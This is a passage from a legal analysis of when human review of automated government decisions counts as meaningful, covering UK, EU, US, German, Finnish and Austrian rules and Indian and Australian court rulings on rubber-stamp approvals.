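Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The safeguards in the new Article 22C have applied since 5 February 2026 (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in making it. This test previously came from guidance and is now in the statute.

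The British rules allow more automation than Article 22. An organisation can generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it provides safeguards that let people get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, so an agency that decides disability claims has less freedom to automate than one that issues parking permits.

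The safeguards do not apply if human involvement is meaningful. Huq points out that this is true even when AI materially influences the outcome. An agency that overestimates how meaningful its reviewers' involvement is will therefore withhold safeguards it owes to applicants. Article 22D, in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, also allows ministers to make regulations specifying cases in which involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

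The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the regulator's interpretation. The ICO published it as draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The draft's criteria are therefore good evidence of how the ICO reads the law, but it could still change them.

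Under the draft, the person should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply these criteria "every time they make a decision about a person". Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because nobody checks the remaining decisions. The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing or building the system does not count, because that work happens before any case arrives and cannot change the outcome of a specific one.

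### Red, amber and green candidates

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers who used automated tools to score job candidates. Most believed that the tools only supported their managers' decisions. But the regulator found evidence that many of the decisions were solely automated in practice, because managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

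In its case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green and also gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

This manager has the authority to advance a red candidate, and the training and information to judge whether the score is fair, but uses none of these before rejecting the red candidates. The regulator therefore treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Decisions about the green candidates have meaningful human involvement if the manager weighs their answers and scores. The amber group may contain both kinds of decision, depending on whose answers the manager read.

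A single recruitment round can therefore produce human decisions about some people and automated decisions about others. The regulator says employers can either ensure that someone is meaningfully involved in the decision about each candidate, or accept that the process is automated and provide the safeguards.

The pattern could be reversed at a benefits agency, where reviewers might study refusals and only glance at grants. The same reasoning would apply because the draft guidance lists both approving and refusing a benefit or licence as legal effects. The invented agency would then be making up to 9,000 automated decisions a month, even if its reviewers handled all 1,000 refusals perfectly.

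The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objects that the British rules cover too little. In its response to the consultation, EPIC (2026) warned of a "massive loophole" if a person can press a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. Taken literally, the draft already covers this case, because the rules still apply when the manager clicks to reject red candidates.

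The objection is stronger as a point about enforcement. The organisation judges whether its own reviewers' involvement is meaningful, and applicants rarely see how long anyone spent on their case. An applicant told that a person made the decision may have no reason to suspect that the safeguards should have applied. Under the draft, organisations should record how the human was involved, which would help an investigator but would be of little use to an applicant who does not know to complain.

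### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk list includes many systems for deciding on public benefits, visas and asylum.

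Most of these duties concern what the overseer is able to do. A system could meet Article 14's design requirements while its users approve thousands of cases unread, as it could with Canada's duty to allow for human intervention. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, those approvals would count as solely automated decisions. The AI Act comes closer to requiring per-case review for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions, including for some police and border work.

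*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection regulator's draft guidance for consultation, drew on Article 14 of the AI Act, although the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and visas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so agencies cannot wait until 2027 to make their reviews meaningful.

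In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The proposal would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. It keeps the word "solely", so the distinction between meaningful and token involvement would still matter.

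The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has turned these general criteria into working conditions for reviewers. It published a report on common misconceptions about human oversight in 2025, then its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. The checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, it recommends that more than one person review the case independently.

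The EDPS presents the checklist as a tool for self-assessment and warns that it is not a test of legal compliance. The number of boxes an institution ticks does not establish whether its reviews are meaningful or token. The checklist is useful here mainly because it treats workload as part of oversight, while most legal definitions leave workload out. It also advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly.

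### New York and the US federal government

American rules on government AI, like Canada's Directive, tend to impose duties on the system whether or not a person reviews its output. New York State went furthest in defining that review. Its LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, defined meaningful human review as review, oversight and control of the automated process by people who understood the system's risks, limitations and functions. These reviewers had to be trained to use the system and have the authority to intervene or alter the decision, including by approving, denying or modifying its recommendations.

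This definition covers authority and competence well, but does not mention time or require the reviewer to consult all the relevant data. It also refers to reviewing the "process", which an agency might cite to justify checking a sample or monitoring the system as a whole. However, the reference to altering "the decision under review" suggests that decisions must be reviewed individually, because a reviewer cannot deny or modify a decision without knowing which one it is. The legislature amended the Act in early 2025, shifting its focus towards an inventory of agencies' AI systems and tools used in employment decisions. The 2024 wording is therefore more useful as a model definition than as a guide to what every New York agency must do now.

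The Office of Management and Budget, which issues instructions to US federal agencies, set requirements for "high-impact" AI in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to important services. This applies "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot avoid the requirements by adding a human reviewer, whereas sufficiently careful human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

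For high-impact systems, agencies must provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, train the people who operate the AI, and let those affected appeal to a human where appropriate. The memorandum does not define suitable oversight in detail. Depending on the system's risks, a federal agency could satisfy the wording by having staff read each file in full, by having a supervisor watch error rates, or by something in between.

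The table compares the effect of human involvement under these rules.

| Rule | What the person needs | Effect of meaningful involvement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Authority, competence, relevant data and real influence before the decision takes effect | The decision falls outside Article 22 |
| UK Article 22A, under the draft guidance | Much the same, for every person's case | The Article 22C safeguards do not apply |
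| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to understand, doubt, override and stop the system | None on whether the Act applies; oversight is one duty among several |
| New York's 2024 definition | Understanding, training and authority to alter the decision | Meets a duty to review |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight suited to the use | None on whether the system is high-impact |

### The criteria applied to batch approval

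The European and British criteria are clearer about batch approval than Canada's Directive because they apply to each person's decision. A Canadian department breaks the Directive if no human makes a level III decision, whereas a European agency that fails the European criteria has made an automated decision, which may be lawful if legislation permits it, as German and Finnish statutes do for some cases.

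Joint release can count as meaningful involvement, since the reviewers consider each file and can change any result until the release. But the reviewers also need to understand how the system reached its recommendation, and at 2.88 minutes per case the hypothetical agency would have trouble showing that they had time to consider anything the system had left out.

An official who signs off a list is in much the same position as the recruitment manager with the red candidates. They may have full authority and access to every file, but if they only glance at a row, the decision in that case is solely automated. The Dutch regulator's standard also weakens the argument that reading a row can amount to reading the case, because the regulator expects reviewers to be able to weigh individual circumstances and further information from the applicant, which a spreadsheet row rarely includes.

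Under the British draft's view of spot checks, if the invented agency reads 500 files before releasing the batch, it has made up to 500 decisions with human involvement and at least 9,500 without. The sample is still useful for checking the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends comparing a selection tool's results with a random sample to see whether the tool selects some groups too often. The EDPS suggests auditing a set share of decision logs, such as 10%, covering both positive and negative outcomes.

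In approval by exception, the 1,000 flagged refusals can receive meaningful review, with up to 28.8 minutes for each. The 9,000 unflagged grants are solely automated, and Article 22 still covers them even though they favour the applicants. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the test is whether this type of decision can significantly affect people. The agency would need legislation that allows automatic grants. Its case would be stronger if the system calculated each award from verified facts, as in the Dutch tax example, and weaker if a risk profile helped to set the amount.

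Approving rules rather than individual cases does not count as meaningful involvement in nearly all cases, because writing or approving the rules is part of designing the system. The ICO's draft makes one exception. If a person sets a simple rule in advance and the system only applies it, as when a shop accepts some payment cards and rejects others, the ICO considers that the person made the decision. The Dutch regulator defines a decision more broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for someone. A licensing system that rejects everyone under 18 might therefore fall outside the British rules on automated decisions, while a Dutch agency using the same system would still need a legal basis and safeguards.

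## Laws that allow decisions without a person on each case

When an agency cannot read every file, the legislature can authorise its automated system to decide cases alone, without the agency having to hire more reviewers or treat a signature as a review. Such a law also provides the legal basis required by Article 22 of the GDPR. Germany and Finland have passed laws of this kind. People still exercise control under them, mostly by choosing which decisions to automate, approving the rules, checking some cases, and reviewing decisions when someone objects.

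### Germany's general rule

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in LexMea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment, as when the law fixes a fee for every household. An authority has discretion if the law lets it choose the outcome, for instance by providing that it "may" waive a fee. It has a margin of judgment if it makes the final decision on whether a vague term, such as suitability for a post, fits the facts.

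Section 35a does not authorise the automation of any particular decision, so another law must. For example, section 10a of the German states' treaty on the broadcasting fee (Gesetze Bayern, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*) lets regional broadcasters issue fee decisions fully automatically and repeats the condition about discretion and judgment.

Under section 35a, the legislature approves a category of decisions. The section does not require anyone to approve the software or check a sample of decisions, and no named official has to sign the decision rules. The authority that issues a decision is responsible for it, as it would be for any other decision.

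When an authority uses automation, the Act requires it to consider any facts a person supplies that matter to the case and that the automated procedure would miss. A bill in the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg paired the same duty with its own version of section 35a. This helps only people who know which facts matter and have somewhere to state them, so an online form with only tick boxes would make the duty hard to fulfil.

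### Tax assessments and mandatory random checks

Taxes fall under a separate rule, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, Germany's general tax statute. It allows a tax office to assess a return entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (Birner, 2023) examines this rule alongside section 35a and a provision for social benefits.

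Risk management systems look for such reasons by comparing returns with wage statements, reports of capital income and other data (Legal 500, *Germany Tax Disputes*, 2025). German tax authorities have a duty to investigate the facts of each case. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that the reform, in force since January 2017, relies on these systems to fulfil this duty.

Section 88(5) of the Code sets minimum requirements for a risk management system. In the English translation published by juris, the federal legal database, the system must ensure that:

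- random selection sends a sufficient number of cases to officials for comprehensive review
- officials review the cases that the system sorts out as needing it
- officials can select cases for comprehensive review themselves
- regular reviews show whether the system is fulfilling its objectives

All four requirements remain in the German text as amended to February 2026, in Omnilex's *Abgabenordnung* (1976).

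The random checks address the main weakness of approval by exception, which is that officials who study only flagged returns can learn how often the system raises a false alarm but not how often it misses an error. A return chosen at random may be one the system did not flag, so an error in it is evidence about all the other returns that passed. Officials also have the power to pull out cases themselves, because an experienced official may notice a pattern that nobody has yet programmed into the system.

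However, the Code does not define "a sufficient number", and it directs authorities to consider cost-effectiveness. The top tax authorities of the states settle the details in agreement with the Federal Ministry of Finance. They must keep those details secret where publication could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation. This is reasonable because a taxpayer who knew that the system ignored deductions below a certain amount could claim just under it every year. But the secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the random sample is large enough to find many errors.

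Lutter and Kreth (2015), writing for associations of German judges before the reform passed, objected more broadly that secret instructions for whole categories of cases, together with secret risk systems, would transfer too much of the legislature's power to the executive. Section 88(5) addresses part of this objection by putting the random checks and the officials' role in the statute, but it leaves the executive to decide in private which returns an official will read.

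A taxpayer can reach an official before the assessment by using a free-text field in the return. Information that the taxpayer enters there as needing an official's attention is itself a reason for an official to handle the case. This safeguard is unusually easy to use, since the taxpayer only has to write a sentence. After the assessment, the taxpayer can lodge an objection with the tax office.

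Tax authorities should normally let people comment before a decision that affects their rights, but the Code allows them to skip this step for automated decisions. When an office replaces a taxpayer's figure with one that an employer or insurer sent electronically, the office is to skip the hearing under the current text, as long as the assessment points out the change. If the employer's figure is wrong, the taxpayer has to notice the error in the finished assessment and object.

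### Finland's approval of the decision rules

Finland's tax administration and Kela, the social insurance institution, had long made automated decisions before a general law covered the practice (Vainio and Helin, 2023, *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö*). Until then, no general administrative statute dealt with constitutional requirements such as legal protection and officials' accountability for such decisions. According to the Finnish parliamentary committee report *Betänkande FvUB 39/2022 rd*, the country's legal oversight bodies had found that both agencies' procedures lacked the necessary legal basis. Two Acts that took effect on 1 May 2023 now provide that basis.

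The first, Finlex's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), allows an authority to close a case without a person reviewing and approving the decision. It can do so only if nothing in the case requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed any parts that do. For example, an official might judge whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job, and the system could then work out how that affects their benefit payments.

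The Finnish Act allows more automation than Germany's section 35a. In its decision *Automated decision-making* (2024), the KEHA Centre, an agency that supports Finland's employment services, cites the government's explanation of the Act, which describes two kinds of case suitable for automation. In one, the answer follows unambiguously from the law and the facts. In the other, the law leaves much room for interpretation, but the authority has a settled practice of deciding cases with certain characteristics in the same way. Finnish officials can therefore exercise judgment in advance for a whole type of case and put the result into the rules.

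A person must write those rules beforehand. The second Act, Finlex's *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023), requires documentation clear and complete enough to show that the rules are lawful. The documentation must explain how the process avoids discrimination, how each case is investigated, and how reasons are given or why none are necessary. It must also name the person who approved it, whose task is to check that its contents are lawful.

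The authority then makes a formal decision to put the process into use and publishes that decision online. It must also appoint one person to be responsible for quality assurance and one to monitor quality and handle errors, but the Act does not require them to be different people. Public employees who carry out these duties have the same criminal liability as civil servants, except that they cannot be punished by removal from office. This matters because an automated decision has no deciding official whom a court or ombudsman could hold to account.

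The KEHA Centre's decision of October 2024 is an example of such an approval. It covers statements about jobseekers that the bodies paying unemployment benefit use in their own decisions. A head of unit presented it and a department director approved it, based on the processing rules and the documents on quality and errors. The system uses only rules, with no machine learning. If a jobseeker volunteers a statement when given the chance to be heard, the case goes to an official.

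Someone who receives an automated decision must be able to request a full review, free of charge, from the same authority or one under the same data controller. The authority may not automate its answer to that request. It must also tell the person that the decision was automated and where to find the decision that put the system into use, but it does not have to name an official who can answer questions.

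Authorities can automate a decision without a right to review when it grants what the applicant asked for and involves nobody else. Other statutes can also allow exceptions to the ban on automated answers to requests for review, and Finnish Customs reports that it has started automating some of these requests under customs legislation. Jobseekers cannot appeal against an employment statement, but they can ask the employment authority to reconsider it. They can also challenge the benefit decision that relies on it, first before an appeals board and then the Insurance Court. Nobody can appeal against the KEHA Centre's decision to use the system, so a jobseeker who thinks the rules are wrong has to wait for a bad result before challenging them.

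The table compares the German and Finnish rules.

| | Germany, section 35a | German tax assessments | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The authority that issues the decision | The tax authority; top state authorities and the federal ministry settle the risk system's details | The authority, with named people for approval, quality and errors |
| What people approve in advance | The legislature approves a category of decisions | The legislature approves automated assessment; the executive approves the risk system | Officials approve written rules, then the use of the system |
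| How someone reaches a human | By supplying facts the system would miss, or through ordinary remedies | Through the free-text field or an objection | Through a free review, which the authority generally may not automate |
| What the law excludes | Discretion and margins of judgment | Returns that give a reason for an official to handle them | Matters that need case-by-case consideration, unless an official has assessed them |
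| Random checks | Section 35a requires none | Mandatory, but with no set number | No express duty; the authority must monitor quality |

Austria has chosen to allow automated decisions more broadly. Previously, a person had to approve every formal administrative decision there, according to *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 23 September 2026, the National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted to let authorities issue written decisions fully automatically, using rules or AI. The responsible state secretary gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples.

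A lawyer can compare a Finnish processing rule with the statute, but if the law allows AI, a model that has learned from past cases may contain no rule to read. In that case, an official can approve only the model's test results in advance. According to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), the Austrian bill also provides for benefits that people receive without applying. This spares people the paperwork, but someone the system overlooks may receive no decision to appeal.

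### Candour, consistency and speed

The best argument for these laws is that they make agencies disclose when no person has reviewed a case. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, warn that an official who gives the final approval may be unable to check what the system has done, which makes the official's discretion illusory. The applicant then sees only the official's signature, whereas a Finnish applicant learns that the decision was automated and can ask for a person to review it. The Finnish authority must also be able to show, for at least five years, which rules decided the case and at which stages a person took part.

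Automation can also make decisions more consistent. Galetta and Hofmann point out that programmed rules apply the same criteria to everyone, which is valuable when many officials are handling a large number of claims. They cite research showing that Norway has automated most tax decisions about individuals and more than 70% of applications to its state educational loan fund. Applicants for routine loans gain little from waiting while an official checks arithmetic the system has already done. But a mistaken rule will produce the same wrong answer in every case it covers.

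Reviewers can spend the time saved on cases that need a person. Suppose a statute let the invented agency's system issue its 9,000 monthly grants alone, while officials decided the 1,000 refusals. At 24 minutes each, the refusals would take 400 of the reviewers' 480 hours. They would use the other 80 hours to check 200 randomly chosen grants, of which about four would be wrong. The agency would still issue around 176 wrong grants each month, but it would have some evidence of these errors, which it would not get from complaints.

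### Hard cases and people who do not appeal

Galetta and Hofmann doubt that a law can separate decisions that involve discretion from those that do not. They call eliminating discretion "an illusion in public law", because programmers have to interpret the law when they turn it into software. This is a serious problem for section 35a, which depends on that distinction. It is less of a problem for the Finnish Act because the Act accepts that officials may exercise judgment in advance. But an official can decide a thousand similar cases the same way and still treat the next one differently, while the system will do so only if its rules provide for it.

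Unforeseen cases are difficult to handle when no person looks at each one. In Finland, the processing rules also determine which cases leave the automated process, so the people who write them have to anticipate what will make a case unusual. Imagine a grant that depends on the income of everyone registered at an address. An applicant has fled a violent partner but is still registered at the old home. The data match the register and the system applies the rule correctly, but it counts the partner's income and refuses someone the grant was meant to help. The case would reach an official only if the applicant explained the situation or the people who wrote the rules had anticipated it.

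Both countries rely heavily on people to speak up when a decision is wrong. India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens* describes a study by Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki, who examined the statements submitted while Finland was drafting its legislation. The article reports that the push to digitalise public administration overlooked ordinary citizens' perspective and turned them into quality controllers. People who are ill, who trust the computer or who do not read the language well may be poor at that job, and they often need the benefit most.

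If the invented agency also automated its refusals, and a third of the 120 people wrongly refused each month asked for a review, even perfect reviewers would correct only 40 of the errors. The other 80 people would go without the money unless the agency found the errors itself. Finland's duty to monitor quality could lead the agency to find these errors, but the Act leaves the method to the authority. A random check like the one in German tax law would be more reliable if it covered refusals as well as grants, because it does not depend on anyone complaining.

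## Courts that have struck down bulk or hurried approvals

Germany and Finland let automated systems decide some cases without an official's approval. Where a statute requires that approval, a person who loses can ask a court whether the official considered the case at all before signing. Indian courts have answered this question most directly, in disputes about senior tax officers who approved dozens of assessments in a day. Australian courts have faced a similar question about ministers who had only minutes to read a file before cancelling a visa.

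### Section 153D of India's Income Tax Act

After Indian tax officials search a home or business, an assessing officer reviews several years of the taxpayer's affairs and drafts an assessment for each. Section 153D of the Income Tax Act 1961 bars an officer below the rank of Joint Commissioner from issuing these assessments without a Joint Commissioner's prior approval, which must cover "each assessment year".

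In *Pr. Commissioner of Income Tax -15 v. Shiv Kumar Nayyar* (2024), the Delhi High Court found no legal error in a tax tribunal's ruling that an assessment was invalid. The taxpayer had declared an income of about ₹1.8 million for one year, and the assessing officer put it at nearly ₹52 million. On 30 December 2018, the officer sent the drafts to an Additional Commissioner, who approved them the same day in one letter covering seven years. A freedom of information request by another taxpayer, Neetu Nayyar, showed that the Additional Commissioner had approved 43 cases that day. The tribunal questioned whether it was "humanly possible" to do this judiciously.

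The Delhi judges relied on two earlier decisions. In *Sapna Gupta* (2022), an officer had approved 85 cases in a day, and the Allahabad High Court agreed that nobody could have studied so many records in that time. It held that the officer must consider each year separately for each taxpayer. An eight-hour day would allow less than six minutes for each of the 85 cases, and about 11 minutes for each of the 43 in Delhi.

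*Serajuddin* (2023), from the Orissa High Court, involved only seven draft assessments, all for one firm. The drafts reached the approving officer just before the legal deadline, leaving little time for review, but the court also objected to the approval letter, which did not mention that the officer had read them. The court held that an approving officer need not give elaborate reasons, but there must be "some indication" that they examined the drafts and found them lawful. Writing "seen" or "approved" is not enough. In November 2023, the Supreme Court dismissed the tax authority's petition to appeal. The dismissal left the ruling in place, but it does not normally turn the High Court's reasoning into Supreme Court precedent.

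In November 2025, the Bombay High Court dismissed more than 60 appeals by the tax authority in a ruling on Citron Infraprojects and connected companies, LiveLaw's *Income Tax Act* (2025) reports. ABCAUS's *Over 30 approvals u/s 153D granted within minutes amounted to total non-application* (2025) reports that several requests reached the Additional Commissioner at 5:02 pm and the approvals went out the same day. The draft assessments contained the dates and numbers of approval letters that the Additional Commissioner had yet to issue. Some drafts applied a tax rate to years before the relevant section became law, and one assessed a company for a year before its incorporation.

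### What the Indian courts treated as evidence

| Evidence | Example | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | 85 cases in a day | The officer could not have read the records |
| One letter for many cases | Seven years approved together | The statute requires approval for each year |
| Silence about the drafts | The letter in *Serajuddin* | Nothing indicates that the officer examined them |
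| Identical wording | The same sentence in every Bombay approval | The text reflects nothing about the particular case |
| Obvious errors | Tax on a company that did not yet exist | A careful reader would have noticed |
| An outcome fixed in advance | Approval numbers already in the drafts | The assessing officer expected approval as a matter of course |

Identical wording proves little by itself, since a careful officer may use a template for routine approvals. The time needed for review depends on how complicated the cases are and how much the officer already knows. Obvious errors are stronger evidence, because even a fast and well-informed reader should catch them.

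The Bombay approvals stated that the officer had acted on a "perusal of records". This did not help the tax authority, because every letter used the same words and the drafts contained mistakes that a perusal should have revealed. A "reviewed by officer" line that software adds to every decision would be equally weak evidence.

In *Pr. Commissioner of Income Tax -7 v. Tirupati Buildings & Offices* (2024), decided three months after the Nayyar case, the Delhi High Court held that the approval order itself must reflect the officer's thinking. An officer who studies a file but writes only "approved" may therefore lose the case because the order lacks a sentence or two about what they checked.

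### Why earlier discussions did not save the approvals

The tax authority's main reply was that the approving officers had known the cases for months. The Income Tax Appellate Tribunal's *Rajesh Kumar Gupta vs. ACIT* (2025), which concerned 69 approvals in a single order, quotes an earlier tribunal decision that sets out this argument in detail. The authority said that in search cases the Joint Commissioner receives the investigators' report at the start, examines the seized documents, and helps the assessing officer write questions and interpret the answers, so it is easy to approve the draft on the day it arrives.

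The tribunal rejected this account because the Act gives the Joint Commissioner no such role in the investigation. The Act requires an independent judgment on the draft, whatever the investigators or the assessing officer have concluded. The account is a plausible description of a busy tax office and could justify a quick approval in a single case, but an officer who helped to build the case may also be a poor check on it. The Bombay judges answered that regular discussions should have caught the glaring mistakes in the drafts.

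The authority also argued that section 153D mentions only "approval", and that judges had added the requirement to think. This argument resembles the signature reading of Canada's Directive, under which an authorised person's signature is enough. The tribunal replied that approval without thought would make the step pointless. Indian courts have thus adopted something close to the judgment reading, although for a different statute.

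A further objection in the Bombay case was that the tribunal had cited errors in only "4–5 cases" but had thrown out the assessments in every case. An error in one draft is weak evidence of how an officer handled another, but the haste and identical wording extended beyond the drafts with errors. An agency with errors in a few files from an otherwise well-documented batch would have a better argument for upholding the rest.

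An invalid approval voids the assessment even if the tax was due. In the case with 69 approvals, the assessing officer had added about ₹57 million to the taxpayer's income for undisclosed jewellery, and an appeal commissioner had already cut this to about ₹9 million. At the tribunal the taxpayer argued only that the approval was mechanical, and won without having to show that the remaining ₹9 million was wrong. The tax authority often cannot fix an invalid approval by approving the drafts again, because it tends to send them for approval just before the legal deadline. In another Allahabad case that the tribunal cites, the officer approved 38 drafts on the last day the law allowed.

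Section 153D covers only searches that began by 31 March 2021, though disputes about them continue. For searches since September 2024, India has assessed several years together as one block. The Income-tax Act 2025, which replaced the 1961 Act in April 2026, keeps that method. The argument that a single letter cannot cover several years is therefore weaker for newer cases. The objection to approving drafts unread should still apply wherever the newer provisions require a senior officer's approval.

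### Minutes and pages in Australia

Under Australian migration law, only the minister may exercise certain powers, including cancelling a visa in the national interest without first hearing from its holder. Courts have held that the minister must still consider the merits of the case. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a dispute over an Aboriginal heritage site, the Federal Court said that considering a document involves "an active intellectual process" directed at it, and later judges have applied that phrase to visa decisions.

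In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia considered two men whose visas the minister had cancelled twice. On 14 December 2016 the court set aside the first cancellations and ordered the men's immediate release from immigration detention. About four hours later, before officials had released them, the minister cancelled both visas again. Migration Alliance (2017) reported that his office had received more than 700 pages less than an hour before. He had at most 30 minutes for one man's case and 13 for the other's.

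The minister's lawyers argued that he could rely on his department's summaries and already knew both cases from the first cancellations. The court accepted that he could use summaries, but found that he had spent too little time on decisions of such importance and set the cancellations aside. Donnelly (2018) agreed that the minister had not engaged with the cases as a whole, but found it paradoxical that the court also went to some lengths to show that parts of the minister's reasoning involved active thought.

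The Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) depended on when the minister started reading. Staff put about 130 pages on his desk at 9:16 am, while a court was still reviewing his previous decision on the same visa. At 10:14 his office learned that the court had quashed that decision, and at 10:25 he signed a new one. The first judge thought the minister might have begun at 9:16, which would have given him up to 69 minutes. That judge had needed more than 20 minutes to read one 46-page attachment, and accepted that the 11 minutes after 10:14 would have been far too short.

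On appeal, two of the three judges concluded that the minister had spent only the 11 minutes. Neither he nor his staff had given evidence that he started earlier, which made those two judges more willing to infer that he had not. He had also signed a statement that he had considered all the information before him, and the majority found this untrue.

Courts have generally rejected this kind of challenge when the minister took about an hour or more. The table gives the reading pace each case implies, though the judges did not base their decisions on it.

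| Case | Time | Material | Average per page | Result on this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carrascalao* (2017) | At most 43 minutes for two cases | More than 700 pages | Under 4 seconds | Too short |
| *Chetcuti* (2019) | 11 minutes | About 130 pages | 5 seconds | Too short |
| *Chetcuti* (2020) | 1 hour | More than 160 pages | About 22 seconds | Challenge failed |
| *Po'oi* (2025) | 1 hour 40 minutes | 414 pages | About 14 seconds | Challenge failed |

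*Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020), in the Federal Court of Australia, arose because a minister cancelled Mr Chetcuti's visa yet again on the day he won his appeal. The judge explained that time alone settles a case only when the official clearly had too little of it to do even a cursory job. Having enough time does not show that the official thought about the case. In less clear cases, the court must look at the substance of what the official did. Mr Chetcuti pointed to two uncorrected errors in the minister's draft reasons, one about a confidentiality label and the other about who had once given him a warning. The judge considered both too minor to show a lack of thought.

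In *Po'oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), a visa holder argued in the Federal Court of Australia that nobody could consider 414 pages in 1 hour and 40 minutes, the reading time the minister had recorded below his signature. The judge replied that the minister did not have to read every page and could decide which parts needed close attention. An official's testimony about how the minister had worked that weekend also helped. The minister had a stack of papers for each of several visa cases. He had put one case aside until he could read a transcript of an audio file, and had queried an attachment in another. Deciding many cases in one sitting was not itself a defect, since he decided and signed each separately.

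Australian courts put the burden of proof on the person challenging the decision and require clear evidence that the official did not engage with the case. In the Indian tax rulings, courts instead expect the approval itself to contain some sign that the official thought about the case. An approval signed without explanation is therefore less likely to be struck down in Australia than in India, unless the applicant can obtain emails or other records showing how quickly the official signed.

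An agency can also lose in court because it acted too slowly. In the Federal Court of Australia's *XPLW v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (2026), the judge rejected the claim that the assistant minister, who had spent an hour and a quarter on the papers, had not considered them personally. But the decision came more than two years after the tribunal ruling it overturned, and officials had not looked at the case for over 18 months of that time. The department blamed its workload, saying that at the end of 2022 it had about 518 such cases waiting and one to three officers to assess them. The judge accepted that resources were relevant but found the delay unreasonable, quoting an earlier judgment that resource limits are largely "the consequence of decisions about priorities". He also found that parts of the decision lacked evidence.

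### Deciding from a summary

In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, allowed a minister to decide a case from papers his department had prepared, without reading the original material. If officials may lawfully do this, much of the argument about how many minutes they spend on each case disappears. Mr McQueen, an American citizen, had asked the minister to restore his visa after a drug conviction. The minister read the department's 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing, but not the 213 pages of letters and other material it had also given him. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *McQueen v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2022), he recorded his decision by circling options on a form, and the department's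 evidence of it was a photograph of a ring binder on someone's lap in a car.

Two lower courts held that the minister had to look at Mr McQueen's own material. They reasoned that Mr McQueen was trying to persuade someone, and that a handwritten plea about his children might make a different impression from an official's summary. The High Court did not doubt this, but held that the law did not require the minister to read the original material. A minister may rely on a summary alone if it is accurate and gives "a full account of the essential content". AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* called the judgment "somewhat mundane" because it mostly restated established principles.

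Those principles limit how far a minister can rely on a department's summary. The law treats the department's knowledge as the minister's own, so the department's mistakes also count as the minister's. If the summary has serious gaps, a court may infer that the decision process was improper. A summary may not be good enough for arguments that lose their force when shortened. If the summary advises the minister to look at a particular document, the minister must at least consider whether to do so.

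The Federal Court of Australia's *TPTN v Assistant Minister for Immigration* (2026) shows how hard it can be to win on these grounds. The assistant minister had not seen course certificates and witness letters that the visa holder had given a tribunal, and the department's summary left them out. The visa holder still lost. He did not argue that the summary was inaccurate or incomplete. The assistant minister had said openly that he relied on it, and he knew the tribunal had found that the visa holder had recovered from drug dependency. The result might have been different if the law had required the assistant minister to hear from the visa holder first.

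### Summaries written by AI

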